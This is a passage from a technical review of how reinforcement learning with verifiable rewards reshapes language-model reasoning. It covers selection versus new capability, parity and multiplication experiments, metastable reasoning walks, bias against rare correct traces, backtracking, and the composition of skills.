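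This identity is the exact form of the "better selection" view. Any two passing traces keep the same relative probability, and a trace with zero probability stays at zero. Anyone could get the same outputs by sampling the base model enough times and keeping the traces that pass the verifier. But conditioning can still make a rare trace likely to appear in a practical number of samples. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and solves it by an unusual method once in 100,000. Conditioning on success raises the unusual method's frequency to once in 100. In 1,000 samples, the conditioned model would almost certainly use that method at least once, while the base model probably would not.

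By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success multiplies the probability of each next token by the base model's chance of success after writing it, then rescales. In the example of the sum, the model opens with "Add" with probability 0.6 and "Pair" with probability 0.4. Suppose it reaches the right total 50 percent of the time after "Add" and 90 percent of the time after "Pair". The products are 0.30 and 0.36, which rescale to 0.45 and 0.55, so greedy decoding now opens with "Pair" instead of "Add".

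The conditioned model's greedy path always passes, because failing outputs have zero probability. This holds even for a problem that the base model solves once in a billion attempts. Real training falls far short of this perfect selection.

### What the formula leaves out

The derivation assumes that training can set each problem's distribution freely. Mroueh states this assumption, and Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution with any setting of its weights. A real model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that favours "Pair" on one problem also changes how the model begins other problems.

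Sharing weights across problems can help. *DeepSeekMath* reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning on questions from only GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) improved on every benchmark tested, including ones in Chinese. The reward came from a network trained to score answers and not directly from a verifier, so this is an imperfect example of RLVR. Sharing weights may also do harm. Conditioning on success never lowers the success rate on a problem, but Yue and colleagues found problems that the base model solved within their sampling budget and the trained model did not. The single-problem formula cannot explain these losses, but interference between problems or training on too few samples might.

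The formula also assumes access to the verifier's verdict. The trained model has no verifier on a new problem, so to match the conditioned distribution it would have to distinguish traces that lead to correct answers from those that don't. Training is more likely to teach it habits that helped on many problems, such as working in small steps.

If the verifier checks only the answer, traces that reach it by unsound reasoning also pass. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training still favors sound reasoning, because it reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Under that assumption, GRPO gives sound traces a positive advantage on average. In the simpler case of filtering, if sound traces pass 90 percent of the time and unsound ones 30 percent, keeping only the passing traces triples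 the odds that a trace is sound.

### Learning parity from a few worked examples

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which this process is simple enough to follow completely. The input is a list of d bits, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product, called the parity. For the five bits 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, the answer is −1.

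The training text contains two kinds of demonstration. A long one gives the running products, here 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, and the last of these is the answer. A short one gives only the answer. A share p of the demonstrations are long. (In this example p stands for the share of long traces, not the success rate.)

The long demonstrations are easy to learn from because each running product is the previous one times the next bit. The short ones are extremely hard to learn from because parity depends on every bit at once, so an answer that leaves out even one bit is no better than a guess. A small transformer can represent the whole calculation in a single pass, so the limits on serial computation do not apply here, but finding the right weights from short demonstrations takes an impractical number of examples.

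After ordinary next-token training, the model reproduces the mixture. It writes a long trace with probability p and gets the right answer. Otherwise, it writes a single token, which is a guess and is right half the time. Its accuracy under sampling is therefore

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

With p at 0.25, that is 62.5 percent. Greedy decoding does worse, at 50 percent, and the reason lies in the first two tokens.

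A long trace always starts with the first bit, x<sub>1</sub>. A short trace starts with a guess, which equals x<sub>1</sub> half the time. So the model writes x<sub>1</sub> first with probability p + (1 − p)/2, which is more than half, and greedy decoding always chooses it. The model then has to continue or stop. Of the traces that began with x<sub>1</sub>, long ones contribute p and short ones (1 − p)/2, which gives

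probability of continuing = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

probability of stopping = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

Continuing is more probable than stopping only if 2p is greater than 1 − p, so p must be above 1/3. Below that share, greedy decoding writes the first bit and stops, and the first bit matches the parity of a random list half the time. Above it, greedy decoding writes a second product and then follows the long method to the correct answer. With p at 0.25, the model continues with probability 0.40 and stops with probability 0.60. The greedy path fails because of this one decision, although the model can carry out every later step.

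### How filtering flips the greedy path

Suppose training now keeps only the correct outputs and fine-tunes the model on them, as STaR does. All the long traces survive, but only half the short ones do. The new share of long traces is

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

One round exactly doubles the odds of a long trace, p/(1 − p), so a starting share of 0.25 becomes 0.40. This is above 1/3, so the greedy path switches to the long method and greedy accuracy rises from chance to 100 percent. From a starting share of 0.01, the switch takes six rounds. These numbers and the table below are calculated from the formulas and are not results that Tsilivis and colleagues report.

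| Rounds of filtering | Share of long traces | Accuracy under sampling | Accuracy under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 51.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 53.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 13.9% | 57.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 62.2% | 50% |
| 6 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 100% |

The change is gradual under sampling, but greedy accuracy doesn't improve for five rounds and then jumps, so the ability would look sudden to someone who measured only greedy accuracy. Traces also get longer, as they did on the bridge graphs, because more of the long ones pass the filter.

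Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this argument for a simplified model made of linear predictors, one for each position in the output. Their first theorem shows that next-token training makes the model reproduce the mixture closely after a number of steps polynomial in d. The model's greedy accuracy is then at chance if p is below 1/3 and perfect if p is above 1/3. Their second theorem covers STaR with a verifier that checks the whole trace. Each round approximately doubles the odds of a long trace, so the number of rounds needed for perfect greedy accuracy grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. The total number of training steps stays polynomial in d as long as the share of long demonstrations does not shrink faster than some power of 1/d.

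### The same effect in transformers

Real transformers behaved much as the formulas predict. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on lists of 50 bits, for 50,000 steps of 256 sequences each. When long demonstrations were common (p = 0.75), greedy decoding quickly became accurate. When they were scarce, its accuracy stayed at chance, while accuracy under sampling settled at (1 + p)/2. In tests with 25 bits and many values of p, the threshold for greedy decoding was again close to 1/3.

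Switching models trained with p at 0.25 to reinforcement learning raised greedy accuracy from chance to 100 percent, using a tiny fraction of the sequences used in the earlier training. The typical output grew from 1 token to 50. STaR, REINFORCE and GRPO all produced this result, and a reward for the final answer alone was usually enough. The main exception was STaR with an answer-only reward and a high sampling temperature, which was unstable. The GRPO runs used groups of only four and no KL penalty, so the effect doesn't depend on the exact setup behind the conditioning formula.

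A reward can make a model use a method more often, but in these runs the model had to learn the method first. If reinforcement learning began before the model had learned to compute the running products, outputs could get longer without becoming accurate. With p at 0.05, switching to reinforcement learning was unreliable after 20,000 steps of next-token training and worked more often after 50,000.

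A 15-bit variation, in which Tsilivis and colleagues added a third kind of demonstration, supports the same point. The new demonstrations skipped about half of the running products, which made them shorter but harder to learn. Models that switched to reinforcement learning after 5,000 steps wrote almost only the full traces. Those that switched after 50,000 steps had also learned the shorter method and used both. With a penalty on length, switching at 50,000 steps produced a model that was accurate and brief, but switching at 5,000 steps made training fail.

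The result of another test is harder to explain. Each step of the long demonstrations was wrong with probability 0.1, and each error carried forward to the answer. After next-token training, the model's sampled answers seemed uncorrelated with the correct ones, but reinforcement learning still produced accurate models under some combinations of algorithm and temperature. One possible explanation is that the right next step remained the most probable, so sampling at a moderate temperature could still produce some error-free traces. Tsilivis and colleagues leave the question open.

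Next-token training alone eventually succeeded on short enough lists. With 11 or 12 bits, some models learned to give the parity immediately, without writing a trace first. But at 12 bits only one run in three did so within 100,000 steps, and the advantage of adding reinforcement learning seemed to grow exponentially with list length.

### Multiplication and school mathematics

Parity is an unusually shallow problem, so Tsilivis and colleagues repeated the experiment with multiplication. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 808,000 examples, some of which showed every step of the school method. When only 10 or 25 percent of the examples included the steps, greedy accuracy stayed close to zero. Under sampling, accuracy in some runs jumped to roughly the share of examples with steps, because the model multiplied correctly whenever it wrote them out. GRPO with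 a reward for a correct final answer then raised greedy accuracy from about 0 to 100 percent in the successful cases.

The threshold for greedy decoding was near 1/2 here, not 1/3, probably because of the format of the examples. A short answer begins with a special marker and a long one begins with digits, so the model chooses between them at the first token, and greedy decoding picks the more common format. A random guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in 10 billion attempts, so a single round of ideal filtering would leave almost nothing but long traces, whereas parity needs several rounds if long traces are rare.

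The hardest setting was seven-digit multiplication with 10 percent worked examples. In all three runs, the model failed to learn the long method during next-token training, and reinforcement learning then failed as well.

The last experiments used pretrained Llama models. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on half of the GSM8K training problems, with reasoning in only 5 percent of the examples, and then ran GRPO on the other half. At first the model mostly guessed. In one example from the first step, 31 of 32 attempts failed, and in the one that passed, the model's only reasoning was "could not solve the problem" before it guessed the right number. After about 100 steps, most outputs contained correct step-by-step solutions. Accuracy quickly reached that of a model fine-tuned on examples that all included reasoning.

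Accuracy then kept rising, but after several thousand steps the model's solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the model was drawing on its pretraining. The reward may still have been selecting among methods the model already had, but from a much larger and unknown set. The experiments on MATH are harder to interpret because these Llama models had probably trained heavily on that benchmark before their release.

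### How rare the worked examples can be

In the parity experiments, the model could already reach the long method by sampling before it was trained. The network could express the calculation, and the base model gave the long method positive probability. With p at 0.25, eight samples include at least one long trace 90 percent of the time, although greedy decoding does not follow one. The same was true of the multiplication models that improved, even though their greedy accuracy was close to zero before reinforcement learning.

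All of this assumes, as Tsilivis and colleagues state explicitly, that the original training data contain correct, detailed demonstrations of the task, even if they are rare. They consider this a natural way to think about internet text. The assumption seems reasonable for school arithmetic, but less certain for problems that few people have solved in writing.

The number of rounds can also understate the work required when long demonstrations are rare. If one trace in a million is long, doubling the odds each round would bring the share of long traces above 1/3 in 19 rounds. But the first round can reinforce long traces only if it samples at least one. The parity runs with STaR sampled 3,200 outputs per round, so a round would include a one-in-a-million trace only about 0.3 percent of the time. Otherwise, the filter would keep only lucky guesses, and the model would train on those.

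## Hard reasoning steps as rare transitions

In the parity experiments, the outcome depended on whether the model made one unlikely choice, to keep writing after the first bit. A difficult proof may need several unlikely steps, such as spotting a symmetry or applying the right theorem, with routine algebra in between. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of reasoning as a random walk and calculates how long it takes to reach an answer. Later papers use similar models to study how a correctness reward affects the unlikely steps.

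### Reasoning as a walk between clusters

Each state in the Markov chain is an assertion, such as a sentence or an equation, and each transition is a reasoning step that depends only on the current state. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect roughly equivalent assertions into dense clusters. Hard steps lead from one cluster to another. They are possible from only a few states in each cluster, and even there they occur with a small probability, of order ε. The base model is a simple softmax predictor that has already learned the transition probabilities.

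A walk like this is metastable, meaning it stays in one region long enough to look settled and only occasionally crosses to another. Someone stuck on a problem may likewise rewrite the same equation many times before having a new idea.

The hitting time is the number of steps the walk takes to reach its target. Suppose there are K clusters of about M states each, and the number of hard steps a typical problem needs grows in proportion to K. Kim and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the expected hitting time is KM/ε. Each part of the formula has a simple explanation:

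- The walk spends about 1/M of its time at a state with an exit, because it moves around the whole cluster quickly and evenly.
- At such a state, it takes the exit with a probability of about ε, so leaving a cluster takes about M/ε steps.
- It has to leave a cluster about K times before it finds the one containing the target.

With 10 clusters of 100 states and ε at one in a million, leaving a cluster takes about 100 million steps and the whole problem about a billion. (This ignores constants and logarithms, as do the figures below.)

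The waiting times add rather than multiply, because the walk can stay in a cluster for any length of time. But if the walk is limited to 1,000 steps, it makes 0.00001 exits on average, and its chance of making ten is below one in 10<sup>50</sup>. Every step of the solution has positive probability, so the solution is in the base model's support, but no practical number of 1,000-step samples would reach it.

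### Finding the hard steps and making them likelier

The formula suggests an obvious improvement, which is to raise ε. Making every unlikely step likelier would not work, because some steps within a cluster are also unlikely and lead nowhere new. Kim and colleagues therefore use a search to find out which unlikely steps are exits:

1. Pick a random state and start about log K separate walks from it.
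2. Let the walks run for about M(log M)<sup>2</sup> steps, which is long enough to visit the whole cluster, and record the states each one visits.
3. Take the states that all the walks visited as the cluster. This removes any outside states that one walk recorded because it left early.
4. Keep the walks going for up to about M/ε more steps. When one steps outside the cluster, mark that step as hard and stop the walk.
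5. Repeat from new random states, about K log K times in all, so that the search is likely to cover every cluster.

With high probability, the search finds every hard step and marks no other step as hard. It takes about KM/ε steps, the same as solving a single problem without the search, and the results help with every later problem.

The training stage gives a reward of 1 to each marked step and 0 to every other step. It uses PPO-Clip, a version of PPO that maximises the average of

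min(new probability / old probability, c) × reward

Because of the cap c, raising a step's probability by more than a factor of c does not further improve the training objective. At each state with an exit, the update raises the scores of the marked steps equally and lowers the scores of all the others equally, so the relative probabilities of the easy steps stay the same. Training stops when ε reaches ε<sub>max</sub>, the largest value the hitting-time theorem covers, about 1/(M(log M)<sup>4</sup>).

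In the example, ε<sub>max</sub> is about one in 45,000. Raising ε from one in a million to this level cuts the hitting time from a billion steps to about 45 million. This change moves only about 0.00002 of the probability at a state with an exit and none at other states, so the model keeps nearly all of its original behaviour.

This also means that greedy decoding never leaves its first cluster, either before or after training. At each state, at most 100 easy steps share almost all the probability, so the most likely of them has a probability of at least about 0.01, far more than any hard step has even after training. Greedy decoding therefore always takes an easy step. It also makes the same move every time it is in the same state, so once it revisits a state it loops forever. The theorem is therefore about reachability under sampling, and the search only finds steps the base model could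 already take.

Kim and colleagues get a much larger change by training a second, smaller model that treats each cluster as a single state. This model takes hard steps with substantial probability, and its hitting time grows with K but does not depend on ε. It produces an outline of the solution, and the base model can fill in the easy steps.

### Why local information is not enough

The search has to explore whole clusters, and Kim and colleagues prove that a more limited search fails on one kind of task. This task adds a calculation to the walk. Each step has a label, such as "flip" or "keep", that acts on a true-or-false value, but only the labels on hard steps count. The learner receives a complete, valid path with all its labels and has to give the final value. Since the path is given, the only difficulty is knowing which of its steps are hard.

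As with parity, a learner that misses one relevant label does no better than chance. A learner with access to the whole graph can run the search, find the hard steps and calculate the answer. The theorem covers a learner given only the path and the states within a fixed number of steps of it, along with all the connections and probabilities there. This learner can identify unlikely steps, but an unlikely step between clusters can look exactly like one within a cluster. Telling them apart requires exploring the cluster to find out whether the step leads out of it.

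Many different graphs therefore look the same locally but give different answers. The number of these graphs and the difficulty of learning by gradient descent both grow exponentially with K. The two possible labels are 1 and −1. If the learner makes only polynomially many gradient queries, each with an error exponentially small in K, it will almost certainly do about as badly as if it always answered 0. To succeed, it would need exponentially many queries or exponentially precise gradients.

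These results do not show that RLVR teaches models to take hard steps. The learner in the negative result is a separate predictor that reads a finished path, so the theorem does not cover a model that generates its own paths and reinforces the successful ones. The positive result rewards rare steps. A marked step receives a reward of 1 because it leaves a cluster, whether or not it helps solve a problem, and no verifier checks an answer. Kim and colleagues call this a curiosity-based reward and leave rewards for correct outcomes to future work.

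### What a correctness reward does instead

*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a correctness reward to a similar model and gets nearly the opposite result. The model's states form layers, and a trace moves down one layer at a time from a question to an answer. Each state has up to about M likely next steps, with probabilities of order 1/M, and may also have rare ones with probabilities far below 1/M<sup>2</sup>. A trace is easy if all its steps are likely and hard if at least one is rare.

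A task in this model covers many questions, and a trace that solves one may fail on another. For example, a language model can tell whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 by comparing digits from left to right, but it has to do the additions to tell whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0. The paper assumes that the share of questions a valid trace solves is proportional to the trace's probability under the base model. Common traces therefore solve most questions, but some questions need a rare one.

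Under these assumptions, training eventually pushes the probability of every hard trace for the task below any chosen threshold. This holds for REINFORCE, for filtering with fine-tuning, and for PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty. The success rate falls towards zero on questions that only hard traces can solve. The proof assumes exact gradients, so a shortage of samples cannot be the cause of this decline.

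One cause is that the easy trace succeeds on more questions, so it has a higher advantage wherever the two traces diverge. The other is the way a softmax model learns. Ordinary policy-gradient training changes the score of each option in proportion to

probability of the option × (success rate after it − average success rate)

Suppose an easy step has probability 0.30 and a hard one 0.01, both always lead to a correct answer, and everything else fails. The average success rate is 0.31, so the easy step's score rises by 0.30 × 0.69 = 0.207 and the hard step's by 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069. The easy step was already 30 times as likely, and this ratio grows even though the hard step is equally good. Conditioning on success, the ideal form of selection, would have kept the ratio at 30 to 1, so training without a KL penalty can be worse for rare solutions.

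The result also depends on a strong simplification. The predictor's only input is its current state, and all the questions in a task start from the same state, so it cannot distinguish questions that need addition from those that don't. It therefore gets the highest average accuracy by always using the method that works most often. A real language model takes the question as input and could learn to use the rare method only where it helps. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model leaves out much of what large models do, and they do not claim that the theorem applies directly to large models.

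### Protecting rare correct traces

Bu and colleagues prove that two changes to training prevent the loss. One is to discard a sampled trace whenever the current model gives it a probability above roughly 1/M. Easy traces stop gaining probability once they pass this threshold, and every valid hard trace ends up with a probability of at least (1 − δ)/M, where δ is a small number that the user chooses. If M is 10 and δ is 0.05, 32 samples are enough to solve any question in the task with 95 percent probability. Bu and colleagues offer this result as a justification for the common practice of dropping problems that a model always gets right. But that practice filters problems based on the results of a whole group of attempts, while the proof assumes that each trace is filtered by its own probability.

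The other change is to add a KL penalty. A strong enough penalty guarantees a minimum success rate on questions that need hard traces and on other tasks that share some of the same states. Discarding common traces does not guarantee a minimum on those other tasks. However, the minimum can be very low, because it has to be smaller than one divided by the number of possible traces.

A small simulation with four layers of two states each compares the methods. Training targeted one task, and the last column shows how often the model still produced a valid trace for a different task.

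| Method | Easy valid traces | Hard valid traces | Invalid traces | Valid traces on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 21.1% |
| REINFORCE | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 91.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Discarding common traces | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% | 55.9% |

REINFORCE reduced hard traces from 27 percent of all valid traces to 3.5 percent. The two remedies roughly doubled the base model's rate of hard traces, but about a third of their output was still invalid. The loss of hard traces mattered less than the theorem might suggest. On the target task, pass@30 ranged only from 0.65 to 0.73 across all methods, including several that change the model's sampling but not its weights. A trace with a probability of a few percent is still easy to find in 30 attempts.

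Real training also works from small groups of samples, and this creates another problem for rare traces. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group contains both successes and failures, and so changes the model, but contains no example of a particular rare kind of correct trace. If all correct traces together have probability μ and the rare kind has probability τ, the chance of this in a group of N is

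(1 − τ)<sup>N</sup> − (μ − τ)<sup>N</sup> − (1 − μ)<sup>N</sup>

The first term is the chance that the rare kind does not appear. The other two remove the groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. With μ at 0.5 and τ at 0.01, the result is 49 percent for groups of 2, 92 percent for groups of 8, 72 percent for groups of 32 and 8 percent for groups of 256. Intermediate sizes, which are common in practice, carry the greatest risk, because very small groups often leave the model unchanged and very large ones usually include the rare kind. An update that raises the probability of the correct traces in the sample can lower the probability of correct traces outside it, even while the overall success rate rises.

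As a remedy, *F-GRPO* gives less weight to groups with many successes by multiplying each group's advantages by a power of its failure rate. With Qwen2.5-7B and groups of eight, this raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1 to 70.3 percent. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) changes the reward within a group, so that the correct solution most probable under the model earns about three quarters of the usual reward and the least probable one earns nearly all of it. The paper also reports that GRPO rarely reinforced improbable correct solutions, but attributes this to the optimiser rather than the GRPO objective. This explanation conflicts with the softmax example above, where the bias comes from the gradient itself.

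### Learning to turn back

Theory predicts that RLVR helps with backtracking. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which here means imitating the shortest correct paths. Kim is also the first author of the paper on metastable reasoning. The model searches a graph in which a fork leads to W branches, and each branch is a chain of K "diamonds" that ends in a leaf. In each diamond, L parallel edges join the same two nodes. One leaf is the target, but the model cannot tell which, so it has to try branches until it finds the right one. Its next move depends only on which edge it just crossed and in which direction.

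The base model picks at random among all the edges at its current node, including the one it arrived by. Imitating shortest paths teaches it never to reverse while moving forward, but those paths contain no backward moves, so its behaviour on the way back from a wrong leaf does not change. After crossing a diamond backwards, it continues towards the fork with a probability of only 1/(L + 1). Otherwise it turns round and goes all the way back to the same dead end. To escape, it must continue towards the fork at every diamond in succession, so the expected search time is of order W × L<sup>K</sup>.

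RLVR rewards the model for reaching the target and subtracts a penalty for each step. Wei and Kim prove that the model then learns to keep going in both directions, forward to the leaf and, if the leaf is wrong, back to the fork. The search time is of order W × K. Near the middle of a branch, training may at first discourage backward moves, because a model facing backwards there may be returning from a dead end or may have turned round by accident. As accidental turns become rarer, the training signal for backward moves becomes clear.

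In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 diamonds per branch and 5 edges per diamond, the expected search time of the model trained with RLVR fell to 900 steps. For imitation on the same graph, the estimate W × L<sup>K</sup> is about 460 billion steps. The base model walks at random, so it could already reach the target given enough time, and the standard formula for random walks gives it an expected time of about 50,000 steps. RLVR therefore made the search more than 50 times faster than the base model's, while imitation made it millions of times slower.

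The correctness part of the reward also doesn't distinguish between attempts, because each one continues until the model reaches the target and so earns the same 1. The attempts differ only in length, so the whole training signal comes from the length penalty. The setting therefore avoids the problem of attempts that all fail. Wei and Kim expect a fixed limit on length to have the same effect as the penalty, but they do not prove it, and most attempts could fail if the limit is tight.

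Imitation works as well as RLVR when the examples include backtracking, since fine-tuning the base model on the RLVR model's traces gives the same W × K search time. The exponential gap also disappears if a separate program stops the model that imitated shortest paths from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction, which reduces its search time to order W × K × L. RLVR has an advantage in this setting because it generates examples of recovering from dead ends, which the shortest paths lack.

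### When training favours a rare step

Under the softmax rule, a correctness reward favours a hard step if that step succeeds more often than average. Suppose the step has probability 0.001 and always leads to a correct answer, while every easy alternative fails. The average success rate is then 0.001, so the hard step is far better than average and the easy ones are slightly worse. Training raises the hard step's score and lowers the others. With exact gradients, the hard step eventually becomes the most probable, so greedy decoding selects it. Bu and colleagues' argument does not rule this out, because it compares a hard trace with an easy one that is also valid for the same task.

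Whether training makes a rare step common depends on how well the alternatives do, as well as on how rare the step is. Training on correct answers tends to suppress a rare method if an easier one solves most of the same questions and the model cannot tell which questions need the rare one. It tends to favour the rare method if the easier ones fail, or if the model can recognise where they fail. Even when training favours the rare method, a step that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common under the plain softmax rule. With sampled groups, the model must also produce the step before the reward can reinforce it, and if a solution needs several such steps in a row, their probabilities multiply.

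Easier problems can help here, because they may need only one of the hard steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a graph task that their simple transformer cannot solve without a written trace. They prove that rewarding only final answers teaches it to move through the graph one node at a time, and that this method extends to longer chains, provided the training data contain enough simple examples. As the share of simple examples approaches zero, learning becomes infeasible. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training on problems that need different numbers of steps. The model learns the short ones first, which helps it learn slightly longer ones. If the training set has a large gap in difficulty, progress stalls, sometimes for a long time, and then resumes abruptly.

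## How a trained model can reach solutions the base model never sampled

Suppose a problem needs six hard steps, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or once in a million attempts. Even with 16,384 attempts, it has only a 1.6 percent chance of at least one success. The model can hardly learn from this problem directly through RLVR, because a group of eight attempts will almost never contain a correct one. But on a problem that needs only one of the six steps, a group of eight contains a success 57 percent of the time. If training on such problems raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the model will solve the six-step problem 53 percent of the time.

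The base model could easily produce every step, but it would practically never have written the complete solution. Training enabled the model to write that solution through selection alone, by making it choose more reliably at each step.

### Compounding

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, build a general account on this arithmetic. If a problem x needs M independent steps and the model gets step j right with probability p<sub>j</sub>, its success rate is

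P(x) ≈ p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>M</sub>

If a solution takes M steps, multiplying the probability of every step by c multiplies the success rate by c<sup>M</sup>. In the example, a ninefold increase in the probability of each of six steps increases the success rate 531,441-fold.

They tested the idea on four calculation systems that a model is unlikely to have practised. In one, the model adds movements along a line, with the distances written as base-7 numbers in letters, and in another it combines moves of a Rubik's cube. They used GRPO to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 3,200 single-operation problems for each system, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6 percent reached a success rate of at least 12.5 percent after training, and those problems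 averaged about 60 percent. The success rate on whole problems also tracked the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

These are large gains, but 128 attempts are too few to show that the base model could not find a solution. A model with a success rate of 2.3 percent would fail all 128 attempts about one time in twenty. Wang and colleagues treat such problems as effectively impossible for the base model, but their example is a five-step problem with a 0.3 probability of getting each step right. The success rate is therefore 0.24 percent, and 1,000 attempts would produce at least one correct solution 91 percent of the time.

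Format failures may account for some of the zeros too. The grader required an exact match with the answer in a box, and the reward on single-operation training problems started near zero and then rose sharply. The models may have been learning to calculate, to write answers in the required form, or both. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously done well.

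### When the model cannot combine the steps

Compounding requires that the model can combine the steps. That was easy in these tests because a chain of operations specifies the next step. In other tasks, combining steps the model can already do seems to be a separate skill.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string, for example by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems that each used one function, with the function's code shown. Then they fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions with the code removed, so it had to memorise what each name meant. This fine-tuned model served as the base model, and the code stayed hidden from then on.

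The next stage was reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward, either on single functions or on problems that included nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)). The test problems used functions that the model had memorised but had not met during reinforcement learning. Training on single functions raised accuracy on single-function problems to about 90 percent, but accuracy was below 25 percent with two functions and near zero with three. Compounding errors alone would have given about 81 and 73 percent. Training that included nested pairs raised accuracy from 5 to about 30 percent with three functions and from 1 to 15 percent with four, although the model had never trained on more than two.

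The errors on three-function problems suggest why. More than half of the base model's responses ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread it. After training on pairs, the model no longer ignored the nesting, and its main error was getting an individual function wrong.

On harder problems, with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On easier problems, with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased. Yuan and colleagues suspect that benchmarks that mix easy and hard problems hide this difference.

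Both models could write up to 8,192 tokens, so the base model had as much room as the trained one. A more serious concern is that the base model had just been fine-tuned on about 116,000 single-function examples, which may have made it look for only one function. Reinforcement learning may then have partly undone a tendency that fine-tuning created. Prompting the base model to work out the innermost function first would help show whether it lacked the skill or tended not to use it.

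What the model learned also helped it in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A version of the model that had also learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17 percent of problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, and training that included nested functions raised it to 35 percent. A model without the Countdown basics failed completely, so skill at combining steps did not replace knowledge of the steps.

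Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown. The trained models solved problems with more numbers than those in training and wrote expressions with structures that had not appeared in training. They learned expressions that divide the calculation evenly before they learned deeply nested ones, and they remained unreliable when most of the nesting was on the right. An expression's structure therefore affects its difficulty even when the number of steps is the same.

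### Does composition need examples?

In other experiments, reinforcement learning failed to teach composition. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 percent on two mathematical skills after training on them separately, but almost always failed problems that needed both. This agrees with the poor results from training on single string functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' results. Its models could already do each calculation, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for chaining three to five calculations together, but they improved only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains.

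An experiment by Qu suggests an explanation: the model must already find a complete solution occasionally. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding 3 to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that mixed them, with 64 attempts at each. Qu then gave some copies of the models 100 or 300 mixed examples and trained every copy with the same GRPO procedure. The table gives pass@64 before and after GRPO.

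| Mixed examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| 300 | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

Without mixed examples, only the Gemma model improved. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. Those few successes were apparently enough, although the model had scored zero on the test set. A model that scores zero on a test set can therefore still have occasional successes that training will reinforce.

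Testing skills separately can also be misleading. Some of Qu's models had practised the second operation only inside mixed examples. They scored close to zero when asked to perform it alone, but used it correctly in some complete solutions. Reinforcement learning raised their success rate per attempt from below 1 percent to between 17 and 40 percent.

A few examples of composition may help the model get started, but fine-tuning on composed examples does not replace reinforcement learning. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Llama 3.2 1B reached 10.46 percent accuracy on a zero-shot test after fine-tuning on composed problems, and 36.93 percent after learning the separate skills and then training with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning did better on problems closer to its training data. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026)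 reports that training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for composed tasks.

### What failed attempts add

Yuan and colleagues also tried several rounds of fine-tuning the model on its own verified solutions to two-function problems. Afterwards, accuracy was only 15 percent on two-function problems and never exceeded 2.6 percent on three-function problems. Reinforcement learning on the same two-function training problems raised these figures to 64 percent and 27 percent. Both methods used the model's correct solutions, but only reinforcement learning also used its failed attempts.

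Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied the difference in a game where a program can check every step. The model starts with a string of letters and has to shrink it to a single letter by applying replacement rules. With the rules ae → c and bc → a, for example, it can turn bae into bc and then into a. They pretrained a small transformer on such steps and gave it a limit of 256 tokens, which is too short to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

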